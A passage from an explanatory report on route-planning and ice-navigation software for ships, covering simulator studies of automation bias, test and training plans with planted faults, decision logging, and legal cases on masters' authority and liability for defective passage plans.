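| Seafarers | 1.76 | 2.78 | 687 s | 710 s |

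"Ice cleared" is the average drop in concentration, in tenths, over a square 120 metres on each side. The times are out of 1,800 seconds.

In the lighter ice, the novices with the aid cleared about as much as the seafarers, but in the heavier ice they cleared slightly less than the cadets without it. Soper found no significant overall improvement from the aid on any of seven measures, which included the ice cleared per distance travelled and the time before a lifeboat could first launch. One of the 14 comparisons, for ice cleared per distance in the lighter ice, favoured the aid at the usual 5% level. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily arise by chance.

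The reported effect sizes for the aid range from 0.16 to 0.84. An effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and a value above 0.8 counts as large. These figures do not show which group did better. For average ice clearing, the reported effect is 0.67, although the aided group was ahead in light ice and slightly behind in heavy ice. Soper's own analysis of the two conditions together implies an effect of only about 0.3.

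The experiment was also too small to rule out a benefit. With 18 people in each group, it had a 69% chance of detecting the largest reported effect, and researchers usually want at least 80%. Soper calculated that reaching 80% would take 24 people per group for the largest effect and 615 for the smallest.

The comparison probably put the aid at a disadvantage. Seven of the 18 cadets without it were in their fourth year and had been to sea, while only one of the aided cadets had done a sea term. The aided group did better than the less experienced unaided cadets on 13 of 14 averages, but those groups were even smaller, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. *An Analysis of Factors Influencing Ice Management Performance in an Experimental Marine* (2023), a peer-reviewed article, later combined the three experiments, but pooling the data does not remove the differences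 between groups recruited years apart.

### Good strategy without the skill to use it

Soper's maps of the ships' positions suggest that the aid helped so little because it gave the novices a good plan that they lacked the skill to carry out. Like the seafarers, the aided novices tended to place the ship up-current of the lifeboat area, where its hull could block the ice. The cadets without the aid had less consistent strategies. But many of the aided novices stayed too far from the production vessel, so floes drifted through the gap, and others moved well below the permitted speed of about 3 knots.

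One participant cleared no ice, although a program that scored only the advice would have marked it correct. The recommended manoeuvre depended on the side thrusters, which the participant had forgotten how to use and was afraid to try. The instructions mentioned the thrusters, but the participant had mostly watched the video.

Soper did not deliberately add errors to the aid's advice, but participants described in exit interviews how they reacted when the advice was weak. One turned the ship around halfway through because the aid suggested it, and ice got past during the turn. Another judged the later suggestions below average and kept to the original plan. In at least one case, the aid suggested something unrealistic for the ship's position, and the user stopped consulting it. A few interviews cannot establish how common each reaction was.

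The participants still gave the aid an average of 3.97 out of 5 for usefulness, much higher than its measured results would justify. This rating is a reason to keep working on the aid, but a crew's approval is weak evidence of better performance.

It is also unclear whether experienced officers would benefit. Soper describes a simulator study by Nilsson and colleagues in which 39 master mariners navigated a busy Hong Kong channel, some with electronic charts and other advanced displays and some with paper charts. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups overall, but experienced officers tended to do worse with the advanced displays, while inexperienced officers tended to do better. A shipping company should therefore test an ice adviser with both its junior officers and its masters.

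### Collision-avoidance advice at Chalmers

In *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (2022), Weber, Aylward and colleagues tested Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a program that suggests how to avoid other ships while following the international collision regulations (COLREGs). Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them students, took part at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. They sailed three scenarios with three ships each, some with AIM and some without, but no one sailed the same scenario both ways. This gave 33 trials with the program and 30 without.

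The navigators wrote down a plan before each exercise, so the researchers could compare it with the program's advice and with what the ship later did:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The navigator and AIM were mainly avoiding the same ship | 44 of 56 cases |
| The navigator's plan matched AIM's first suggestion | 40 of 55 cases |
| The navigator carried out the original plan, at least roughly | 51 of 58 cases |
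| The navigator correctly predicted what another ship would do | 67 of 109 cases |

Only 17 of the 40 matching plans were close matches. The other 23 used the same kind of manoeuvre, but usually later and with a larger turn or change of speed. Much of this difference arose because the researchers had set AIM to act up to 24 minutes before the ships were due to pass.

The navigators may have seen AIM's advice before they made their plans. According to one passage in the report, the instructor switched AIM on after they completed their questionnaire, but another passage lists AIM among the information they could use for the plan. If they had seen the advice, it could account for some of the agreement. In seven cases, the navigators made a different manoeuvre from the one they had planned, which Weber and colleagues attribute to either AIM or other ships' unexpected movements. A better test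 would have officers submit a plan before they see the advice, then record any change before the ship moves.

Agreement also does not show that a plan is safe. In one head-on meeting, AIM suggested turning to port when the ships were 12 nautical miles apart. Only one navigator had considered turning to port. If the other ship had turned to starboard, as expected under the regulations, both would have moved towards the same side. AIM assumes that other ships keep their course and speed, much as the local ice planners assume that floes stay still.

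In the group interviews, navigators were more forgiving of later disagreements with the program when its early suggestions had matched their own thinking. When an early suggestion looked wrong, they tended to dismiss the program. A test in ice should therefore plant faults both early and late, because an officer may treat a bad suggestion very differently after a run of good ones than at the start.

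The before-and-after method would transfer well to ice navigation, but the results are less useful there. The collision regulations give the officer and the program a common standard, but two competent masters may choose different routes through the same floes. The Chalmers scenarios also had good visibility and no wind or current. Aylward (2022), in *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support for maritime*, used data from several such studies with 65 bridge officers and 16 traffic-service operators, and found gaps between how designers intend people to work and how they actually work. These gaps are a reason to test an ice aid during a full watch with radio calls, paperwork and a change of officer.

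### Faults that nobody notices

Automation bias can cause an officer to enter a bad lead because the program recommends it, or to keep going at full speed because no growler alarm has sounded. The second error is harder to study because, unlike following bad advice, it may leave no visible decision for researchers to examine.

In an experiment by Pazouki and colleagues, which Soper summarises, 12 cadets watched recordings of a simulated passage. The alarms for traffic conflicts and for leaving the planned course worked at first but failed in later scenarios. Most cadets trusted automation highly, but in this small study those with more trust were not clearly slower to notice the failures. The researchers asked the cadets to note when the systems were not working, so officers who are not looking for faults would probably take longer to notice them.

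A fault that causes position errors can stay hidden for hours. For example, a satellite receiver might lose its signal and start estimating the ship's position from heading and speed. An unmeasured half-knot current would then put the ship 6 nautical miles off its track after 12 hours. The autopilot would steer by the estimated position, so the chart would show the ship on its planned track and no course alarm would sound. The officers on three successive four-hour watches would each see a normal display, and after each quiet watch the next officer would have more reason to trust it.

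A radar range to charted land would reveal the error, but only if somebody takes one and believes it. An officer who expects the satellite position to be right may assume that the radar is wrong or that the echo comes from a different headland. Soper also cites a study by Westin and colleagues, in which errors in position data made path predictors fail and officers' limited understanding of these displays contributed to accidents. A crew should therefore practise comparing satellite and radar positions and deciding what to do when they disagree.

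The people in the Memorial and Chalmers experiments were steering their ships, so neither experiment shows how quickly someone on the bridge or ashore would react to a fault after watching software steer safely for three hours. Boredom may slow that person down, but a 30-minute exercise is a poor test of this. A test for supervisors should last as long as a real watch and include some faults near the end. For remote operators, it should also use the actual screens and data link.

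### Losing skill, and what training can restore

The aided novices in Soper's experiment also illustrate the danger of losing skill. They knew where to put the ship but had trouble getting it there. An experienced officer who rarely steers by hand could have similar trouble, able to recognise a dangerous floe but slow to judge the ship's turn. None of these experiments followed officers over several seasons, so they do not show how quickly officers lose this skill or how much practice would prevent the loss.

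There is good evidence that training improves ship handling. In 7/10 ice in Soper's study, the cadets with two training sessions cleared an average of 2.95 tenths, compared with 1.76 for the novices with the aid. Moradi Avargani, Thistle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the influence of an adaptive instructional system (AIS) on participants’*, randomly assigned 24 novices to two kinds of simulator training. Both groups practised pushing ice, clearing it with propeller wash and blocking it with the hull. One group received standard feedback, while a program diagnosed the other group's weaknesses and gave advice based on experienced seafarers' guidance.

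In the final test, the group with tailored feedback reduced the ice concentration by 1.23 tenths more on average, and by 2.68 tenths more at the end. Both differences were statistically significant. However, the program also decided how often this group repeated a scenario, while the other group completed a fixed number. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from extra practice. The experiment did not test whether the novices kept their skills until another season.

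Better handling does not necessarily make people better at noticing faulty automation. In the study by Pazouki and colleagues, half the cadets had a briefing on the passage with paper charts, but the briefing was not clearly related to how quickly cadets noticed the failed alarms. With six cadets in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only a short briefing, so it provides little evidence about months of practice with faulty systems.

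Seven of Soper's 18 participants named the written instructions among the parts of the aid they used least. One participant who read them near the end of the run said they worked better than the video. A short explanation beside the recommended track may therefore help officers more than a full page they have to open.

Even a clear explanation can be wrong. If a program misclassifies old ice as first-year ice, it may label a route safe and give first-year ice as the reason. That explanation accurately describes how the program reached its result, but it gives the officer another reason to believe the mistake.

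### A study of 139 ships

Simulator studies cannot show what happens over months of ordinary service. MarineLink's *Study From Orca AI, NorthStandard Highlights Role of of AI on Navigational* (2026) reports on a much larger study by Orca AI, which sells a navigation aid, and NorthStandard, a mutual insurer of shipowners. The study covered 139 ships and more than 10.8 million nautical miles. After the ships installed Orca AI's platform, severe close encounters with other vessels fell by 22% within the first six months and by 52% over 12 months.

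The study compared the first three months after installation with months 10 to 12. The ships had the platform in both periods, so the comparison does not show how they performed without it. The result could mean that crews learned to use the platform well. Crews could also have improved with practice, become more careful because they knew the system was recording them, or sailed in different weather. For a ship that installed the platform in January, for example, the study compared winter with autumn.

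A change of route could have a large effect on the rate of severe encounters. Suppose ships have 10 severe encounters per 100,000 miles in busy waters and 1 in open waters. If the share of miles they sail in busy waters falls from 50% to 20%, the overall rate falls from 5.5 to 2.8, or by 49%, even though no officer navigates any differently.

MarineLink reports smaller reductions in two busy areas, 36% in the North and Baltic Seas and 18% in the China Sea and Japan Sea. The ships must therefore have improved more elsewhere or sailed less in waters with many encounters. The regional figures are still encouraging, and the insurer has good reason to want fewer collisions. But the report mentions no control group, and Orca AI has a commercial interest in a good result.

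A shipping company could run a stronger study by choosing half its ships at random and showing their crews the warnings. On the other ships, the same software would record encounters without displaying anything. Both groups would sail in the same seasons and have their encounters counted the same way, and the company could turn on the warnings everywhere after a year. The Orca AI study counted encounters between vessels, so a study of an ice aid would also need to record groundings, damage and besetting.

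### What a clean record can establish

A company may point out that its system has completed hundreds of passages without an accident. If n passages end without one, the upper limit on the accident rate p, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 passages without an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the accident rate is about 1% per passage. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 5% chance of completing 300 passages without an accident. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to show this. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 passages without an accident.

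The record also needs to be compared with that of crews without the aid. If those crews had one accident in 2,000 passages, they would have an 86% chance of completing 300 passages without an accident, so 300 accident-free passages with the aid would not show that it makes the ship safer.

The calculation assumes that the passages are independent and that conditions stay the same. Three hundred trips through one strait in a mild winter provide little evidence of how the system would perform in a severe winter elsewhere. A major software update also weakens the earlier record, because part of it comes from a version of the system that the ship no longer uses.

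Companies can learn more quickly from near misses than from accidents because near misses happen more often. But a growler detector's log omits every growler the detector missed, so to find near misses, companies should also collect officers' reports and have someone review samples of the camera recordings.

### A test and training plan

The developer or owner should begin with a simulator test that compares officers with and without the aid. The software version must stay the same throughout. Soper kept new runs out of the aid's library for this reason, so that later participants did not use a different program from earlier ones. An ice-going crew could meet faults such as these:

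| Planted fault | What the officer can check | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's ice chart has today's date | The ice edge is miles from its charted position | Time until the officer stops relying on the chart |
| The detector misses a growler | The radar shows a faint echo, or the lookout sees the growler | Closest distance and speed |
| The chart position drifts by half a knot | The radar range to charted land does not match | Size of the error when the officer notices |
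| The planner keeps going into closing ice | The track closes astern and the ship slows down | Whether the ship turns back in time |
| The display freezes | The time of the last update stops changing | Delay before the officer takes over |

Officers must be able to detect each fault from the bridge, or the test will only measure luck. Faults should also be rare, because an officer who meets five in an hour will soon distrust everything, which won't happen on a ship where the software fails once a month. The test therefore needs many officers, with a few faults each. If each officer met one fault, distinguishing a group that catches 80% of faults from one that catches 50% would require about 39 officers per group.

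A single ship does not have that many officers, so the developer should pool results from several crews. The ship's own exercises can still reveal individual weaknesses, but a crew that catches all 20 planted faults could have a true miss rate as high as 14%.

The developer should set the pass mark before the test begins. For example, it might require officers with the aid to have no more hard impacts than those without it, and to catch at least 80% of the planted faults. A good average should not make up for failure in fog or closing ice. If crews fail in those conditions, the owner can limit the aid to easier ones while the developer improves it.

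Next, the aid spends a season on board recording its advice without showing it to the officers. They navigate as usual, and the developer later compares their decisions with the advice. The comparison reveals false alarms and unusable routes without exposing the ship to them. It can't show how officers would react to the advice, so a supervised trial with the display switched on has to follow.

Each officer should learn to handle the ship in ice without the aid before using it. Simulator sessions can then introduce the aid, its known weaknesses and planted faults. After each session, an instructor should review the available evidence with the officer and ask when the officer first doubted the advice. Officers should also practise rejecting advice when the master or a remote operator wants to follow it.

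During the ice season, each officer should regularly make a passage without the aid, in daylight and moderate ice, with an experienced colleague on the bridge. The crew switch off the route advice and automated steering but leave on the alarms required for safety. They work from the original ice charts and radar and calculate the risk score by hand. One passage in five is a reasonable starting point, and the owner can increase the share if officers become slower or have more hard impacts.

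Passages in moderate ice do not prepare officers to take control when the software hands over in fog, ice pressure or close pack. They should practise these takeovers in the simulator, including some in the middle of a turn, before each season and after any major software update.

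## Recording decisions and assigning responsibility

After ice damages a ship's hull, the master, owner, insurers and software supplier may all describe the software's routing advice differently. By then the route display has changed and the ice service has issued a new chart, so only a record made before the damage can show what the software recommended and what the officer could have known when accepting it.

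### What to record

An investigator should be able to reconstruct what the officer saw and run the calculation again. For route advice, the ship needs to keep at least the following:

| Item | What to keep | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The ice chart, forecast, depth data and ship settings, with their times | Whether the information was old or wrong |
| Software | The version of the program and of any trained network | Whether an update changed the advice |
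| Advice | The route, score and warnings exactly as displayed | What the officer saw |
| Alternatives | The other routes the program offered, with their times and risks | Whether a safer choice was available |
| Response | Who accepted, altered or refused the advice, and when | Whether anyone had time to check it |
| Reason | A line of text or a voice note from that moment | Why the officer agreed or refused |
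| Outcome | Track, speed, ice met and any hull measurements | Whether the advice led to the damage |

The ship should save a copy of the ice chart, because a link to the latest chart will open a different one the next day. It should also record when the satellite image was taken and when the chart reached the ship. If a newer chart arrived an hour before the decision but the program failed to load it, the arrival time will reveal the fault.

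The officer's reason is the hardest item to collect. IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V Safety of Navigation* (2002), part of the main international convention on ship safety, requires a ship that departs from a mandatory routeing system to log the reason. A company could apply the same rule to computed routes. But if officers have to explain only their refusals, accepting the advice is less work than refusing it, which encourages automation bias. It is better to ask for a short reason whether they accept or refuse. For manoeuvres among floes, the officer can add it afterwards.

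Large ships already carry a voyage data recorder. Under the standard IMO adopted in 2012, the recorder stores the ship's position, speed and heading, conversation on the bridge, the radar picture and the electronic chart display, among other things. It keeps at least the last 48 hours in protected capsules and 30 days on a separate medium. The recorder would probably preserve the route on the chart display and any remark the master made about it, but it might miss a planning program on a separate laptop, along with the ice data used to plan the route and the alternatives considered.

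Under the broader logging rule in IMO's MASS Code, the log should contain enough detail to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including automated decisions and any remote operation. The ship should be able to protect the data during an accident and retrieve them afterwards, and the flag state and accident investigators can ask for them. The Code also applies the convention's rules on voyage data recorders to every MASS. Those rules cover ordinary cargo ships only from 3,000 gross tonnage, so the Code appears to extend them to smaller ships.

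The Code's minimum storage period is 30 days, which is too short for many disputes. Cargo owners usually have a year to sue under the Hague Rules, a widely used set of terms for carrying goods by sea. A company may not discover damage below the waterline until the ship next enters dry dock. It should therefore keep the record of each ice passage for at least a year, and longer once it knows of damage or a claim.

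Storage is not a serious obstacle. A steering program that saved a 50-kilobyte plan every second would produce 4.3 gigabytes a day, or 1.6 terabytes a year, which fits on a single disk. Camera video takes more space, so the ship could keep only the minutes around alarms, hard impacts and takeovers, plus random samples to catch ice that set off no alarm.

The software maker should not hold the only copy of the log, because it may become a party to a dispute. The master also needs access, because without the log they may be unable to prove that the screen did not show a chart's age. The Code's logging rule mentions the flag state and investigators but not the crew.

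### The master's authority

International law protects the master's right to reject advice. *Master's discretion* (2024), Knowledge of Sea's study notes for deck officers, quotes the SOLAS rule that nobody, including the owner and the charterer, may stop the master from making or carrying out a decision that, in the master's professional judgment, is needed to protect lives and the sea. In Britain, *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (1997) used similar words for decisions necessary for safe navigation. An owner who configured a steering program to lock out the helm during a manoeuvre would find it hard to reconcile that with either rule.

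The MASS Code keeps the master responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times, whatever the mode of operation. The company's safety management system should also maintain the master's overriding authority. IFSMA's *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026), from the international federation of shipmasters' associations, emphasises that this applies even when the master is ashore. The master of an ordinary ship also remains responsible while asleep, but can ask the officer who was on watch about their decisions. If a program was steering, the master needs its log to review what it did.

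Masters do not always feel free to use their authority. CHIRP, a charity that collects confidential safety reports, published one from the short-sea trades about charter contracts that specify which side of the ship must lie against the quay, regardless of wind and tide. According to the report, masters who asked for extra tugs faced harsh questioning, and those who did not comply risked being removed from the ship. One report cannot show how common this is, but the International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members insure shipowners' liabilities, also writes that some masters may hesitate to use their authority for fear of repercussions.

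Route software could increase this pressure. An office ashore that might otherwise only suspect that a cautious master lost time can point to a computed route that was 14 hours shorter. A company that wants its masters to refuse bad advice should therefore review accepted routes as well as refused ones, and should not rank masters by how often they follow the program.

### A master who refused the recommended route

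The bulk carrier Hill Harmony made two voyages from Vancouver to Japan in 1994 under a chain of time charters, contracts in which a charterer hires a ship with its crew for a period. According to UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony*, the charterers ordered the master to take the northern great circle route, the shortest path over the globe, on the advice of Ocean Routes, a weather-routing service. The master had met heavy weather on a similar voyage some months before and took a longer route to the south. This added about 7.7 days to the first voyage, according to *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, a law journal article on the case. The charterers refused to pay for the extra time and fuel.

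Under the contract, the master had to follow the charterers' orders about the ship's employment and sail with the utmost dispatch. But the contract also included the Hague Rules, which excuse an owner from liability for the master's errors in navigation. The outcome depended on whether choosing an ocean route counted as employment or navigation.

The arbitrators classed routing as employment and found that the master had no good reason to refuse. The High Court disagreed, ruling that routing was navigation and that the master could choose any route, justified or not. The Court of Appeal allowed him any reasonable route. In December 2000 the House of Lords, then the highest court, restored the arbitrators' decision.

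Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001) reprints parts of the judgment. Lord Bingham said that charterers may direct the route, subject to safety and the terms of the contract. Lord Hobhouse rejected the wish to avoid heavy weather as a reason for departing from that route, since ships are built to sail safely in it. The arbitrators had evidence that 360 ships had used the northern route within three months. The exception for errors in navigation did not protect the owners, because it does not cover a choice to disregard the contract.

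A master may still refuse an order that exposes the ship to a risk the owners have not agreed to bear. Lord Hobhouse added that the master must refuse in extreme situations. But according to *Whistler International Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd (The Hill Harmony)*, a short case summary, the master's view of the danger does not settle the matter. Arbitrators can later examine the master's reason for refusing.

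Ocean Routes had much the same role as a route planner today. Its advice became binding only when the charterers turned it into an order. If a charterer orders the master to follow a computed route, the master needs a safety reason to depart from it. The case does not oblige the master to follow a route from a planner the shipowner has installed if no charterer has ordered that route.

Evidence that 360 ships had crossed the Pacific safely persuaded the arbitrators in the Hill Harmony case, but similar evidence would be weaker in ice. Twenty ships that went through a strait last week may have had stronger hulls, and the ice has moved since. A master who refuses a route because its ice chart is 40 hours old, or because the POLARIS score has fallen below zero, has a more specific reason than the master of the Hill Harmony had. A master who knows that a particular wind builds up ice pressure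 in a certain bay also has a more specific reason, but should record it at the time. Many charters also contain an ice clause that limits where the charterer can send the ship.

The House of Lords did not have to decide who pays if the master follows the advice and the ship is damaged. UK P&I Club writes that owners generally receive an indemnity for the consequences of following employment orders, but generally bear the risks of navigation themselves. After an ice accident, the owner would blame the ordered route, and the charterer would blame the crew's handling of the ship.

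### A defective plan as unseaworthiness

In May 2011 the container ship CMA CGM Libra was leaving Xiamen, China, for Hong Kong when its master took it out of the marked channel and it ran aground on a shoal. An official notice had warned that the water outside the channel was shallower than the chart showed, but the crew had not recorded this warning on the passage plan or the working chart.

Olsen (2021), in *End of sea passage for “CMA CGM LIBRA”*, puts the salvage costs at about $9.5 million. The shipowners asked the cargo owners for $13 million under general average, a rule by which everyone with property at risk on a voyage shares the cost of saving it. About 8% of the cargo owners refused to pay, saying the shipowners were at fault, and the shipowners sued them for about $800,000.

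Two provisions of the Hague Rules conflicted. A carrier must exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy before and at the beginning of the voyage, but it is not liable for the crew's negligent navigation. The owners argued that a passage plan only records navigational decisions, and that they had met their duty by providing a competent crew and everything needed for safe navigation.

The carrier lost in all three courts, finally in the UK Supreme Court's *Alize 1954 and another (Appellants) v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021). The judges held that negligent navigation can itself make a ship unseaworthy, and that the navigation exception gives no defence if the unseaworthiness causes the loss. The usual test of unseaworthiness is whether a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have had it fixed before the ship sailed. The carrier cannot delegate the duty of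 care, so it was liable for the mistakes of the master and second officer, even if its planning systems were sound.

A bad plan makes the owner liable only if the defect is serious enough and causes the loss. Olsen stresses how clear the evidence was in this case. The master admitted that he would have stayed in the channel if he had known about the shallow water, which he could not see. Two barristers who had represented the cargo owners write in Quadrant Chambers' *Unseaworthiness in the Supreme Court* (2021) that they expect causation to be much harder to prove in many other cases.

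The court did not mention route software in its judgment, but an owner would probably gain little by arguing that a program wrote the plan. The court was concerned with how the plan affected safety, and its reasoning would apply equally if a program had left out a depth warning.

The test is harder to apply to ice information, which goes out of date during the voyage. The Supreme Court accepted that a defect may not make a ship unseaworthy if someone could reasonably be expected to correct it before any danger arose. If a ship sails ten days before it reaches the ice, nobody expects the crew to navigate the pack using the ice chart that was on board at departure. A hidden fault that will stop the program from loading newer charts is more serious, because the crew may not know that anything needs correcting.

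The timing of the mistake can also determine who bears the loss. If a fault in the program leads an officer to approve a dangerous route in port, the cargo owners can argue that the ship was unseaworthy when it sailed. If the officer approves the same route three days later, at sea, the carrier can call this an error in navigation and may owe the cargo owners nothing. The cargo owners would then need the program's version history to try to prove that it was already defective at departure.

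Responsibility for the software maker's own mistakes is less clear, and the CMA CGM Libra case leaves the question open. A carrier may not be liable for carelessness before it had responsibility for the ship, unless it could reasonably have discovered the resulting defect. The carrier might argue that a faulty program that came with the ship is like a badly welded hull. The cargo owners could reply that the carrier had in effect hired the software maker to do part of its planning. Their reply is stronger if the maker computes each route on its own servers, or if the fault came with an update the carrier recently installed.

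Olsen expects claimants to demand more planning documents after the judgment, and owners to need better records in response. A company that can produce the chart, the computed route and the officer's checks has a real chance of proving due diligence, though such records may also show that nobody checked anything.

### Software makers, data suppliers and certifiers

Under the MASS Code, those who develop, deploy or operate software should have mechanisms for accountability, and investigators should be able to trace the software to them. The Code has no chapter on liability, so it does not determine who pays. A shipowner's claim against a software maker depends mostly on their contract and on national law. If the contract limits the maker's liability to one year's fee, say $40,000, the owner can recover at most 2% of a $2 million repair, unless a court sets the limit aside.

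The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. A sailor injured because of a defective planner could therefore claim compensation from its maker, but the companies that own the ship and cargo could not use the directive to recover their losses on the hull or the goods.

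The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This could matter for PolarRoute, which the British Antarctic Survey offers under an open licence. If a company sold a product that included the program, that company could still be liable for defects.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act leaves the approval of marine equipment to an existing directive, so most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to such equipment. The European Commission must still take the Act's requirements into account, including those on logging and human oversight, when it writes new technical rules under that directive. An optional ice planner may not count as marine equipment, since the directive covers items that international conventions require flag states to approve. Amendments in 2026 changed parts of the Act, so makers should check the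 current text.

Suppliers of ice data are often public bodies. Under SOLAS, governments agree to issue information on weather, waves and ice at least twice a day, and to keep nautical charts up to date as far as possible. These are promises between states, so a shipowner who receives a bad ice chart would still need a basis for a claim in national law. The shipowner can more easily bring a claim against a private firm that resells the chart if the firm removed or misstated the time of the satellite image.

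A classification society may issue certificates on behalf of the flag state. Under the MASS Code, the annual survey should include operational records, and a software update that may affect the system's stability can require another survey. An inspector who skipped these checks may have to explain why. A certificate confirms that the system met the rules at the time of the survey, but does not guarantee that it will load later ice charts.

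The flag state's main duties are to approve, supervise and investigate. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), the international law scholar Friedman writes that it is uncertain whether a spill caused by an autonomous ship would count as pollution under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which describes pollution as something that humans introduce into the sea. She notes that the convention separately obliges states to prevent pollution from ships. People also decide to build, certify and operate an autonomous ship, which is a good reason to treat its oil spill like any other.

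### Permits and instructions from shore

An instruction from a coastal authority has more force than a program's recommendation. Russia requires ships to get a permit before entering the Northern Sea Route. The permit depends partly on the ship's ice class. It may limit the ship to certain months, areas or ice conditions, or require an icebreaker escort. A route planner has to treat these conditions as hard limits.

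Neither a permit nor Canada's acknowledgement of an ice message guarantees that the ice will be safe on the day the ship arrives. If the permit allows independent navigation in light ice and the officers see heavy floes ahead, the permit is not a reason to continue.

An instruction can also conflict with the master's judgement once the ship is under way, for example if the shore authority tells the ship to join a convoy through a closing lead. The master can report the ice conditions, ask for confirmation and propose a safe place to wait. If the danger is immediate, the master should act first and report afterwards. The SOLAS rule on the master's discretion supports this, but a master who refuses may still face a delay, a penalty or the loss of a place in the convoy. The two English cases do not show how a Russian court would judge the refusal.

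When an officer ashore gives an instruction, the ship's crew should log who gave it and what ice information that person had. The officer may be passing on a recommendation from the same program that the ship uses, based on the same chart. The master would then be mistaken in treating the instruction and the ship's own program as independent opinions.

### Responsibility without control

Making the master responsible for everything can be unfair. A master cannot inspect the millions of numbers inside a neural network, and may have no say in which program the company buys or when the company updates it. With 12 seconds left to respond, even a competent officer may fail to prevent a collision with ice. If the inquiry then concludes only that the master was responsible, nobody examines the decisions of the people who designed the display, set the alarm delay or reduced the crew.

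Friedman finds a related tension in the draft MASS Code. An autonomous function works without human intervention, but the Code also requires human oversight, and she doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist in practice under these rules. The adopted text still contains both provisions. They are compatible if the person only has to be able to intervene, but they then need enough time and information to do so.

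The main argument for a single responsible master is that a ship in danger needs one person who can act without asking anyone else. If the master, an adviser ashore and the software maker shared the decision, they could spend the last minute before an impact waiting for one another. The Code's rule of one master at a time guards against this.

The argument justifies giving one person command, but not making that person bear the whole loss, and the law often separates command from liability. In the CMA CGM Libra case, the master and second officer made the planning mistake, but the owners could not recover the money. The master is more exposed to criminal charges and to losing a professional licence, which an employer cannot take over. In these proceedings, investigators should ask whether the display showed the necessary information, whether the master had time to use it and whether the override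 worked. If any of these was missing, they should look next at whoever was responsible for providing it.

### An outdated chart and a damaged hull

Suppose a PC7 cargo ship is sailing under a time charter in Arctic waters outside Canada on a Wednesday in late October 2027. Its planning program uses an ice chart based on a satellite image from Monday at 06:00. A newer chart reached the ship on Wednesday at noon, but the program failed to load it. The screen shows "Route calculated Wednesday 14:00" but not the age of the ice data. The master accepts the route at 14:20. An ice adviser ashore, who sees the same screen, has no objection.

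On the old chart, the ice ahead is 7/10 thin and 3/10 thick first-year ice, which gives a POLARIS score of +1 and no speed limit. On the new chart, it is 6/10 thin and 4/10 thick, which gives −2 and a recommended limit of 3 knots. At 18:00, in darkness, the ship hits thick ice at 8 knots, with about seven times the kinetic energy it would have had at 3 knots. Water floods a hold and ruins some of the cargo, an engineer breaks an arm, and the repairs cost $2 million. The satellite image was 60 hours old at impact, and ice drifting at half a knot can move 30 miles in that time.

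| Party | Argument against it | Its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Accepted the route without asking how old the chart was, and kept 8 knots in the dark | The screen hid the age of the chart and showed a normal score |
| Company | Used a program that hid the age of its data, and did not train the crew to check it | It tested each version and told crews to check image times |
| Charterer | Ordered the shortest route through the ice | The order was subject to safety, and the speed was the master's choice |
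| Ice adviser | Agreed without looking at another chart | The contract covered only general advice, and the master decided |
| Shore authority | Allowed the ship into the area | The permit did not describe the ice on that day |
| Software maker | Its program ignored a new chart and gave no warning | The manual told users to check the chart, and the contract limits its liability |
| Ice service | Supplied the ice information | It delivered a correct chart six hours before the impact |
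| Classification society | Did not find the fault | Nobody asked it to examine an optional planner |
| Flag state | Certified the ship | Its rules did not require approval of advisory software |

The ice service has the strongest reply if the ship's log confirms when the new chart arrived. The master's reply is weaker than it looks because the score does not account for darkness. If the lookouts could see only 200 metres ahead, 8 knots may have been too fast even with a correct chart.

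The owner and its hull insurer would probably pay for the repairs first, then try to recover the money from the charterer or the software maker. To recover from the charterer, they would have to show that the ordered route caused the damage, rather than the speed or the failed update. They have good evidence of a fault in the software, but the contract may limit how much they can recover from its maker. The engineer can claim against the employer and, if EU law applies and the program is new enough, against the software maker under the Product Liability Directive.

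The cargo owners' claim depends on when the fault began. If the program was already failing to load new charts when the ship left port, they can argue that a prudent owner who knew this would have fixed it before the ship sailed. The company would then have to show that it took proper care, for example by testing whether new charts loaded. If the fault came from an update during the voyage, or the program worked and the master chose the wrong file, the exception for errors in navigation may protect the company.

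If the screen had shown "Ice data 56 hours old" in red when the master accepted the route, the software maker would have a much better defence and the master a worse one. The company would still have to explain how its crews usually treated the warning. If its logs showed that officers across the fleet had accepted 200 routes with the same message and nobody ashore had reacted, it could hardly present this master's decision as an isolated mistake.
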